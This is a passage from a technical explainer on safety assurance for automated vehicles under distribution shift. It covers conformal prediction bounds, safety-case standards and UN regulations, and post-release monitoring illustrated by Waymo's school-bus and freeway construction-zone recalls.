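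With SCOD, the distance error exceeded its calculated range in about four of five time steps. The zero collisions are therefore an experimental result and do not follow from the theory behind the filter, so Yun and Azizan call their safety assurances empirical.

Yun and Azizan also chose to remove about 15% of the calibration examples, those with unusually high or low uncertainty. When they kept nearly all the examples, the margin for distance more than doubled and only 28.3% of the runs reached the goal. But a safety engineer should worry about examples with low uncertainty and a substantial error, so an assessor should ask to see the removed examples.

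### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a bound on the next error, without assuming anything about the network or the shape of the error distribution. Engineers collect n calibration errors on data that the network did not train on, and choose a permitted miss rate α. The bound is:

C = the k-th smallest error, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Suppose a prediction network has forecast the positions of 99 pedestrians, each from a separate encounter, and α is 10%. Then k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.8 metres, a circle of that radius around the next forecast has at least a 90% chance of containing the pedestrian.

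This is because the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, itself included, if they are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the full proof.

Distribution shift breaks this step. Suppose errors are spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres in the calibration data and between 0 and 3 metres in fog. An error in fog is more likely to rank near the top, and the 1.8-metre circle contains only 60% of pedestrians. Tibshirani and colleagues measured a similar effect in recordings of noise from aircraft wings. After a shift in the inputs, intervals designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so 82.2% of the time.

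The guarantee has limits even without shift. It holds only on average, so a circle that contains 90% of pedestrians overall could contain 95% by day and only 45% at night, if a tenth of them appear at night. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in 10,000 also takes at least 9,999 calibration errors, because with fewer the formula requires a larger error than any recorded.

### Weighted, adaptive and robust versions

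Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration error an importance weight, the ratio q(x)/p(x) used earlier to reweight test results. Suppose 9 of the 99 errors come from rain, but rain makes up a third of driving on the road. Each rainy error counts five times as much as a dry one, so if dry errors have weight 1, the weights add up to 90 + 45 = 135. A new rainy input adds 5, which the method assigns to an infinitely large error because the true one is unknown. The bound must cover errors with a total weight of at least 126, which is 90% of 140.

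If the nine rainy errors are the largest, the weights of all errors up to and including the third-largest add up to 125. This is just short of the required total, so the bound is the second-largest error. Without weighting, the bound would be the largest dry error, which would cover none of the nine rainy ones.

With known weights, Tibshirani and colleagues brought coverage (the share of intervals that contain the right answer) back to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from trial to trial. A common estimate of the equivalent number of unweighted errors is (Σw)²/Σw². In the rain example, this is 135²/315, or about 58 unweighted errors instead of 99.

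The weights correct only for covariate shift. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also treats label shift, for which the weights depend on the answers instead of the inputs. Neither set of weights corrects for a changed traffic rule. If the calibration data contain no snow, no weights can correct for snow. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) adds that the standard method assumes the operating distribution does not depend on the calibration data. A developer breaks this assumption by sending cars to the streets where earlier errors were small.

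Adaptive versions adjust the bound during the drive. For a miss rate of 10%, the software might widen the circle by 9 centimetres after each miss and shrink it by 1 centimetre after each success, so that the changes balance when one forecast in ten misses. These versions need no weights, but they guarantee the miss rate only on average over time. If fog suddenly adds 1.8 metres to every error, the circle may need 20 misses to grow by that much. At ten forecasts per second, a car going 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time, and the miss rate for the whole drive can still be 10%. The software also has to learn the right answer soon after each forecast, which is possible for forecasts of motion but not for a pedestrian whom the detector never found.

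Robust versions enlarge the bound in advance so that it holds for every distribution within a stated distance r of the calibration data. If the shift can increase each error by at most half a metre, a bound of 1.8 metres becomes 2.3. If up to 5% of cases can change arbitrarily, engineers can use the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th, because coverage that starts at 95% and falls by five percentage points is still 90%. Justifying r is difficult because it requires data from the new conditions or an assumption about them.

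### Planning with a generative model of the environment

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use a generative model to keep the robust bound from becoming too large. They assume that the car can observe a quantity that describes the current conditions, such as traffic density. In their simulation, this is how fast the other road users move sideways. The method has four steps:

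1. Before deployment, train a generator to produce typical forecast errors for each value of this quantity.
2. During the drive, measure the quantity and generate errors for that value.
3. Calculate the conformal bound from these errors and enlarge it for inaccuracy in the generator.
4. Plan a path that avoids the resulting circle around every other road user.

Each calibration score is the largest scaled error over all road users and time steps, so that the guarantee covers the whole drive. The simulation had two lanes and two moving obstacles, with ten environments that differed in where the obstacles were heading. Rahaman and colleagues trained the generator on five of them. Four of the others lay between training environments, and one lay just beyond them.

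| Planner | Result, with a 90% target |
|---|---|
| Fixed calibration data | Frequent safety violations when the car planned only once |
| Generated errors, bound not enlarged | Safety violations when the car planned only once |
| Generated errors, bound enlarged using test data | Target coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten environments |
| Generated errors, bound enlarged by a formula | Target coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten environments |

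Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when coverage was poor, so a low collision count does not show that the bounds are valid.

A 90% target still permits a collision in one drive out of ten. It would be easy to generate a million errors to support a much stricter target, but the guarantee would then depend on the generator's accuracy for extremely rare errors, and the real data contain almost no information about those. The guarantee also requires the planner to always find a path, and enlarged circles make that harder in dense traffic. Rahaman and colleagues leave other road users' reactions to the car for future work. They report planning times below half a second with 500 to 1,000 generated errors, but their simulation advances in steps of an eighth of a second, so a real car might need a faster version.

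### Checking the assumptions on the road

Most of these checks need a source of ground truth, such as a test car with more accurate sensors or a sample of labelled recordings.

| Method | Assumption | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network verification | Road inputs lie in the verified set | Count the logged inputs that fall inside it | Most inputs fall outside |
| Learned perturbation set | The generator can reproduce the real condition | Film the same scenes in clear weather and fog, and search for a matching z | No z within δ comes close to the real image |
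| Perception contract | Perception errors stay within the contract | Compare estimates with a reference sensor, separately for each kind of weather | The true distance falls outside the set, or estimates jump faster than a vehicle can move |
| ATOM-CBF | Errors grow no faster than the uncertainty score | Compare errors with scores on shifted recordings | Large errors with low scores (needless stops suggest the opposite fault) |
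| Weighted conformal prediction | Only the input frequencies have changed, and the weights are right | Measure coverage separately in rain and in dry weather | Coverage stays low after weighting, or a few inputs carry most of the weight |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | The car can tolerate short runs of misses | Replay drives with sudden changes and find the longest run | Long runs of misses despite an average on target |
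| Robust conformal prediction | The shift stays within r | Estimate the distance again from new recordings | The new estimate exceeds r |
| Generated calibration errors | The observed quantity captures the shift | Compare drives with the same value in different places | Error sizes differ although the value is the same |

Engineers can also count misses for every conformal method, but they need to allow for chance in the calibration data. With 99 calibration errors and a 90% target, true coverage typically varies by about three percentage points from one calibration set to another, even without shift. A miss rate of 13% over 1,000 independent forecasts would therefore be unremarkable. A rate of 20% would be strong evidence of shift, and so would a rate of 10% if nearly all the misses came from the same two foggy mornings.

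## Building and judging the safety case

Every method described so far depends on an assumption that someone has to defend, for example that artificial fog resembles real fog or that a new city is no harder than the old one. A safety case combines these assumptions in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim might be that a driverless car poses no unreasonable risk on its routes in Bristol. Claims about the brakes, detectors and fallback support the top claim, and test results support those narrower claims.

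Small doubts add up in a safety case. If the case needs 20 claims to be true, and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, there is an 18% chance that at least one is false.

### What each standard covers

| Standard | Subject | Example with a stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electronics and software | A memory error corrupts the detector's output |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Unsafe behaviour without a fault | Every part works as designed, but the network misses a sign in fog |
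| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Both problems in parts that use AI | The training images contained too little fog |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | The content of the safety case | The developer has to explain how the car copes with fog |

ISO 26262 assigns each hazard a level from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. At level D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours. If a car meets ten pedestrians an hour and its detector misses one in 10,000, the detector would fail about once per 1,000 hours, even with no fault in its hardware or code.

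ISO 21448 covers such failures, including those in unsafe scenarios that nobody has yet identified. It applies where safety depends on sensors and software interpreting a situation correctly.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. In ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the committee explains that AI applications are too varied, and the field changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. The document instead sets out principles for a separate safety argument in each project. Its main demands on developers are:

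- **Data:** manage each dataset from collection to maintenance, analyse how gaps in it could violate a safety requirement, and link every data requirement to the safety requirement behind it.
- **Training:** justify the choice of AI method, train and evaluate the model on separate datasets, and assess how the car's computer differs from the one used in development.
- **Monitoring:** collect data from the field, re-evaluate the safety argument periodically, and validate and approve the system again after retraining.

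Developers must also tell the engineers of the surrounding system where the AI falls short, so that those engineers can add a safeguard or narrow the ODD. The acceptable miss rate comes from the hazard analysis, which ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to the other standards, so an engineer could do all this without learning what that rate is.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and a developer must address each item or explain why it does not apply. The standard also requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation to check whether the claims in the safety case still hold. It does not set a pass mark for driving or prescribe specific tests.

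These documents change, so an assessor has to check which edition a developer used. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026), a survey, still lists the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 is a first edition in a provisional format that ISO can later develop into a full standard. UL 4600 reached its third edition in 2023. The newest, ISO/TS 5083 (2025), gives guidance on the safety of a whole Level 3 or 4 system. Its scope, as given in BSI's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, exempts any system that was already in operation or under development when the document was published, including the large robotaxi fleets of 2025.

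### An argument for a stop-sign detector

Richard Hawkins of the University of York wrote a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800, which the British Standards Institution published as *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025). It traces a detector from its requirements to its test results, as did the work on the SMIRK braking system, which followed York's AMLAS method.

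In a stop-sign example, Hawkins derives three requirements for the detector from the number of signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles and the car's braking distance. The detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, rarely report a sign that isn't there, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins combines these into a single target, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90, which the detector must reach at every listed level of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

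The car is meant for the UK, but the 52,000 images were taken on German roads with a different camera. The developers removed German signs that UK roads lack and added artificial fog, glare and rain. They started training from a network built for an autonomous truck. A separate team prepared the verification images. The chosen model met the target at haze levels up to 0.5.

The part of the argument that concerns fog can be written out as follows:

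| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector's mAP for stop signs is at least 0.90 in all the fog that the ODD permits on UK roads |
| Evidence | On images from a separate team, the model reached 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 |
| Assumption about Q | Fog on the car's routes stays within that level, and causes no more errors than artificial haze on German images |
| Doubt that would defeat it | Real fog may hide signs that artificial haze leaves visible, or may be denser than 0.5 |

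The assumption is doubtful because scores in artificial fog predicted scores in real fog poorly in the ACDC comparison. The haze level also has no physical unit. If 0.5 means that a sign loses half its contrast, it corresponds to a sign 80 metres away when visibility is about 350 metres. When visibility is 100 metres, a sign loses half its contrast at only 23 metres, so the test would not cover most of the 80-metre range. Hawkins's aim is for the detector to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, but the example describes no test of human drivers.

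An assessor could raise other doubts without any new data:

- A detector that finds 90% of signs and raises no false alarms has an average precision of 0.90. It meets the combined target but misses 10% of frames, twice what the first requirement allows. Hawkins notes that developers have to justify the target against all three requirements, and the example leaves that work undone.
- A detector could meet the 95% requirement by missing a few frames of every sign or by missing one sign in 20 completely.
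- The listed conditions form 1,728 combinations, and the data requirements ask for samples of every viable one. With 43 classes of sign, the original images average about 1,200 per class, so they cannot cover all the combinations for every class unless many are impossible.
- Removing German signs does not add British ones. The data also show signs placed for traffic that drives on the right.

Hawkins presents the example as one pass through a process that developers would repeat, and says the results might lead them to limit the car to a certain level of fog. To support the claim without that limit, they could record signs in real fog with the car's own camera. By the rule of three, 300 separate signs without a complete miss would put the rate of complete misses below 1% for the fog they recorded.

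### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who only checks that every claim has a document attached would probably accept the stop-sign argument. These questions are more likely to expose a weak one:

- Which places, seasons and software version does the top claim cover, and do the tests cover the same ones?
- If every component just meets its target, does the whole system still meet the requirement from which the targets came?
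- How many separate encounters, days and places does each percentage represent?
- Which pieces of evidence share an assumption? A simulator and a runtime monitor developed with the same artificial fog can both be wrong about real fog.
- How many models did the team try, and what happened to the tests that failed?
- Which conditions does the safety case exclude, and how does the car recognise them in time?
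- What observation would make the developer withdraw each main claim, and who is looking for it?
- Who chose and pays the assessor, and can the assessor order a new test or pick the scenarios?

HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) treats the search for contrary observations as part of the safety process. The British engineering company proposes collecting data from vehicles in service to validate the safety case's assumptions and find out where the operator needs to act.

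### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum, WP.29, adopted the same technical rules for automated driving in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU countries, Japan and the UK, and binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the US, China and Canada, and it takes effect only where a country writes it into its own law.

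The GTR has existed since the vote, but Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the regulation on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) puts the membership at 62, so at least 13 would have to object to block it. That seems unlikely, because the members that voted in June agreed unanimously.

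Both sets of rules apply to Level 3 systems and above, in cars, buses and lorries. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's technology blog, explains that they prescribe no fixed test procedure. Manufacturers have to show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, and the rules specify the kinds of evidence:

1. **Safety management system.** The manufacturer sets up audited procedures for managing risk over the system's whole life.
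2. **ODD analysis.** The manufacturer describes the operating conditions and works out which scenarios the system must handle. Authorities audit whether these cover what is reasonably foreseeable.
3. **Tests.** The manufacturer tests the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and has to show that the simulation is credible.
4. **Safety case.** Claims, arguments and evidence connect the results to the required level of safety, and an authority or its assessor reviews them.
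5. **Reporting in service.** The vehicle records safety-relevant data, and the manufacturer monitors performance and reports significant safety events.

Under the 1958 agreement, manufacturers that get a vehicle approved in one member country can sell it in the others without further checks. This saves much repeated work but creates a distribution-shift problem. A French authority might approve a car that then drives in Norwegian snow or on the left in Britain, so the car's safety case has to cover those conditions too.

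According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to countries that receive an approved vehicle. The UK replied that the rules apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A receiving country therefore depends on the skill of an assessor it did not choose. HORIBA MIRA's proposal would reduce this dependence through a separate deployment approval, in which someone assesses the vehicle for the place where it will run.

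The benchmark of a competent and careful driver also leaves room for interpretation. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it and to allow for national differences, but it treats no method as better than the others. One company could compare its system with average crash rates and another with a model of an attentive driver, so their claims would be quite different.

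### AI in the UN rules

WP.29 wants its rules to be technology-neutral, so the same safety case has to cover hand-written code and neural networks. This avoids tying the law to one generation of software, but it means the authority must decide what evidence is adequate for a network. WP.29's earlier recommendations, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), are more specific about AI software updates, advising against those that significantly change a certified function without renewed certification.

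Governments have made several proposals since the vote, which the regulation database GlobalAutoRegs lists:

| Proposal, autumn 2026 | Content | Importance for distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, end-to-end systems | Identify the problems, discuss possible special requirements, then amend the rules | Investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause |
| Netherlands, AI management system | Audit how a company handles data, training, changes and monitoring | Retrained models could avoid a new approval |
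| UK, gaps in assessment | Compare each requirement with the provisions for assessing it | Some requirements have no specific assessment |
| UK, separate approval of the driving system | Let a supplier obtain approval for a system that goes into several vehicles | A new vehicle can change the camera's position and the braking |

Under the Dutch proposal, authorities would not have to test every model update. But a company can follow good procedures and still produce a network that performs worse in rain than the last one, so an audit of procedures cannot replace a test of the new version. The proposal is also in tension with the 2024 advice on renewed certification. The UK's paper on separate approval avoids a similar weakness by suggesting that engineers still validate the system in each vehicle.

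None of these proposals is law. A working group will begin work on the second phase of the rules in The Hague on 7 December 2026. According to its mandate, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, it should deliver draft amendments by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. Until then, assessors will have to judge end-to-end systems under the general rules.

### Approval in Europe, the United States and China

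| | Who decides before sale or service | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A national type-approval authority | Tests, documents and an audited safety management system |
| US | The manufacturer, for federal vehicle standards; some states also require a permit | Self-certification, plus whatever the state requests |
| China, from July 2027 | The government, under a mandatory national standard | GTR-based requirements with more detailed national provisions |

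The EU had rules for fully automated vehicles before the UN vote. In their preamble, the European Commission explains that these systems are too complex to be assessed by tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios. The EU can adopt a UN regulation as a requirement or as an alternative to its own rules, according to a later proposal (European Commission, 2025).

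The EU AI Act affects this process only indirectly. It exempts vehicles covered by type-approval law from most of its obligations for high-risk AI. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules, however, it must take into account the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. An assessor who finds poor training data therefore has to object under the vehicle rules rather than the Act.

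In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which were written for human drivers. No federal authority approves the driving software in advance, and NHTSA acts mainly through crash reports, investigations and recalls. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the states it reviews into three groups. Georgia and North Carolina require little more than registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require a plan for dealing with police, self-certification through a state channel and reporting. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require a permit.

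California ties its permits to a certified ODD, so the state has a say when a company wants to drive in new conditions. Texas, which began requiring permits in September 2025, does not define an ODD. A company that adds night driving or a snowy route there could therefore face much less scrutiny of whether its old evidence still applies.

GTR No. 26 could bring federal rules closer to the safety-case approach, but it does not oblige the US to adopt such rules. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process and, if it cannot adopt a GTR, to notify WP.29 with reasons. For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed a chapter on safety cases. The comment period runs until the end of July 2027.

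China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN working group in January that the national rules would build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. Detailed provisions make manufacturers' results easier to compare, but they cover only the situations their writers anticipated.

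### The dispute over safety cases

Supporters of safety cases argue that no fixed test could suit both a motorway lorry and a city robotaxi, because their operating distributions have little in common. A published test also becomes less useful once developers train for it, as a fog test set does after repeated use. With a safety case, each developer must explain why the evidence fits the planned service, and a regulator can demand more evidence when the service changes.

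Critics reply that the developer starts with the conclusion. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should instead try to show that it is unsafe. Such confirmation bias contributed to the deaths of all 14 people aboard a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a competent safety case would have identified the danger. The people who prepared the actual safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had a long service record. A robotaxi company with hundreds of millions of safe miles could easily make the same mistake in a new city.

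There is also a dispute about who should decide how safe is safe enough. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argued in comments on the EU's draft rules that regulators should set the acceptable level and manufacturers should show that they meet it. It also criticised requirements that had no matching test, and questioned how an authority would assess compliance with another country's traffic rules. The UK's comparison suggests that Regulation No. 185 still has requirements without matching tests.

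ETSC's position is persuasive for the top-level target, because a company has an interest in choosing a lenient one. It is less persuasive for individual components, because the acceptable miss rate for a detector depends on the other sensors and the fallback. Regulators can also combine mandatory tests with a safety case. A small set of tests, some unannounced, would catch gross failures and allow comparisons, while the safety case would cover conditions the tests leave out.

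Developers can reduce confirmation bias by recording possible objections alongside their claims, as in the stop-sign table. Such objections are called defeaters in Assurance 2.0, the approach that *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) builds on. But developers may list only objections they can answer, so someone else should add to the list and be rewarded for finding one that invalidates the safety case.

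Regulators can measure an assessor's skill by planting errors in a copy of a safety case. Suppose an assessor finds 7 of 10 planted errors and 14 genuine ones. If the genuine errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, the case contains about 14/0.7 = 20 genuine errors, of which about 6 remain undiscovered. Genuine errors are often harder to find, especially when they concern a condition that nobody has considered, so 6 is probably too low.

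## Monitoring and re-verification after release

A safety case covers one software version on one set of roads. After release, developers update the software, add cars and enter new cities, so assumptions that were true at release may stop being true. Engineers keep taking measurements to check the most important assumptions. If a measurement crosses an alarm limit, they look for the cause and restrict the service or fix the software. They verify the changed system before lifting any restriction. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles and report significant events, but each developer must decide what to measure and when to act.

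### Choosing safety indicators

An indicator is most useful when it tests a particular assumption in the safety case:

| Assumption | Indicator | How it can miss a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cars stay stopped until a school bus retracts its stop arm | Early departures per 1,000 encounters with stopped buses | The car's log omits buses that the car did not recognise |
| The company knows about planned road closures | Closures that cars met without warning, per 1,000 freeway trips | A car that drives through a closure unnoticed produces no report |
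| Remote staff answer the car's questions correctly | Wrong answers in a random sample that a second person checks | The second person sees the same poor image |
| Fog stays within the tested range | Share of miles with visibility below the tested limit | The nearest weather station is far from the road |

The first indicator counts encounters rather than miles because school buses hardly run in summer. A rate per mile would fall in July even if the cars drove past every bus they met. Engineers also need information from outside the car, such as bus cameras or complaints, to find failures missing from the car's own log.

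A developer that monitors only crashes will find defects too late. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus defect described below, or from the incidents behind its second recall over closed freeway lanes.

### An alarm limit for a rising event rate

Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Suppose a fleet of that size normally has two early departures a week. If the events are independent, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A basic control chart puts the alarm limit three standard deviations above the mean:

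alarm limit = 2 + 3 × √2 ≈ 6.2 events

The alarm therefore goes off in any week with seven or more events. At the normal rate, this happens by chance about once in 220 weeks. But if a software update doubles the rate to four a week, only 11% of weeks reach seven, and engineers wait nine weeks on average for the alarm.

A cumulative sum, the method described earlier for detecting fog, reacts faster to a modest rise. Each week, engineers add the new count to a running total and subtract three, which is halfway between the normal and doubled rates. If the result is negative, they reset the total to zero. An alarm goes off when the total reaches five.

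| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The alarm goes off in week 6, although no single week had seven events. This version gives a false alarm about once in 190 weeks and detects a doubled rate after about five weeks on average.

The expected count has to grow with the fleet. If encounters double and the cars drive as well as before, four events a week are normal, and the old weekly limit would cause a false alarm about every nine weeks. A chart suits only minor events that occur fairly often. A single serious event, such as a car passing a bus while a child is in the road, should start an investigation.

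### The school-bus recall

Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, explains how this feature came to cause illegal passes of school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The feature predated the release but had not caused this behaviour before.

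| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the software release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known early departure, which Waymo found through field monitoring |
| October | Engineers analyse a rising rate of illegal passes and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
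| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's engineers found the cause by investigating the rising rate, which is how an indicator should work. But the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in the 56 days between the first known event and the end of the installation. NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 17 October because of a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta that had stopped for a school bus and then driven around it, close to students who were getting off.

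A company can also restrict its service while it works on a fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses carry students. Austin ISD says Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and refused. In a letter to the company, the district counted five violations after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. But Waymo received another citation on 1 December, its 20th of the school year, according to Community Impact (2025).

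In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. This is relevant because passengers without a Waymo might ride with a human driver who also passes school buses. But a good average does not show how the cars behave around school buses. The dispute called for comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass illegally per bus encounter. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report does not include them.

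### Whether the fix worked

Waymo's recall report links only 12 citations to the defect, the last on 14 November 2025. At least eight of the 20 Austin citations are therefore not among those 12, and some may have had other causes.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A test of the new software alone could not have exposed this failure, because the car stopped correctly and then followed the assistant's wrong answer.

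In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy is adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. NHTSA is also investigating what caused these later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

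Both statements can be true, and neither gives a rate. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months, while the fix had been in place for almost a year when the query opened. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have followed the fix, although the monthly rate would have dropped by about three quarters. Even then, the fix would have left some causes in place. Waymo's figure may instead understate the problem, because the months since March include the summer holidays and a citation requires a camera or a witness. Comparing illegal passes per encounter before and after the fix, separately for each cause, would settle the question.

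### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, starting with Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first problems with construction zones, and a second recall followed five months later.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
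| 20 April | Waymo begins reviewing these incidents, and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software, and begins to resume freeway service on 25 June |
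| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes in eight more incidents |
| 9 November | Three cars enter freeway lanes closed off with cones |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo, which has paused freeway service nationwide, files a second recall |

The May suspension covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to SFist (2026). The June software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff help more.

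On 6 November, Waymo made a further update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (recall notice, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The three incursions followed on 9 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV said this had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. It also cited a car that tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Kelety (2026) reports that, according to the DMV, three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November. If that date and the one in the recall notice are both right, groups of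 three cars entered construction zones twice within five days.

Waymo describes the problem more mildly. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company attributes the incursions to unusual circumstances and says they caused no collisions or injuries. It calls the recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Filing a recall is a responsible way to handle a known defect, and the absence of injuries matters. But even if the incidents were independent, 11 without a collision rule out only a collision risk above 24% per incident. The incursions also recurred after a completed remedy, which is more concerning than a first failure.

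The second recall covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a final remedy and keeping its driverless cars off freeways. As it did after the floods, the company has narrowed the operational design domain until it can change how the car reacts. The DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

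These incidents also came in groups, which violates the control chart's assumption that they are independent. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, so a weekly count is too slow. After the first incursion, the company should route the rest of the fleet around that stretch of road within minutes.

### What the filings establish about cause

Both recall reports leave the field for the cause blank, but their defect descriptions give some information about it. The school-bus report names the release, the changed component and the older feature that responded badly to the change. The first freeway report says cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, which doesn't show which problem occurred in which incident. Neither report mentions training data.

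The school-bus defect was probably a distribution shift inside the car. The roads and buses were the same, but the older feature received different predictions than before. This inference follows closely from Waymo's account, and it holds whether Waymo's engineers wrote the feature as a rule or trained it, because a threshold that suited the old predictions could fail with the new ones.

The freeway incidents may have happened because the training data contained too few closed lanes, or because the planner had always given construction zones too little weight. The recall covers software from March 2022 to May 2026, which suggests a long-standing weakness instead of one bad update, but is consistent with either cause. More images of cones would help if the perception system missed the construction zones, but would do little if the planner gave them too little weight. Engineers with access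 to the logs could distinguish the two causes by checking, for each incident, whether the perception system had reported the cones before the car drove between them.

### Evidence after a software update

Change control is the procedure by which a company records each change, works out what it affects and decides which tests to repeat. The changes include new maps, different cameras and a larger fleet as well as new code. Some evidence remains useful after an update:

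| Evidence | Use after an update |
|---|---|
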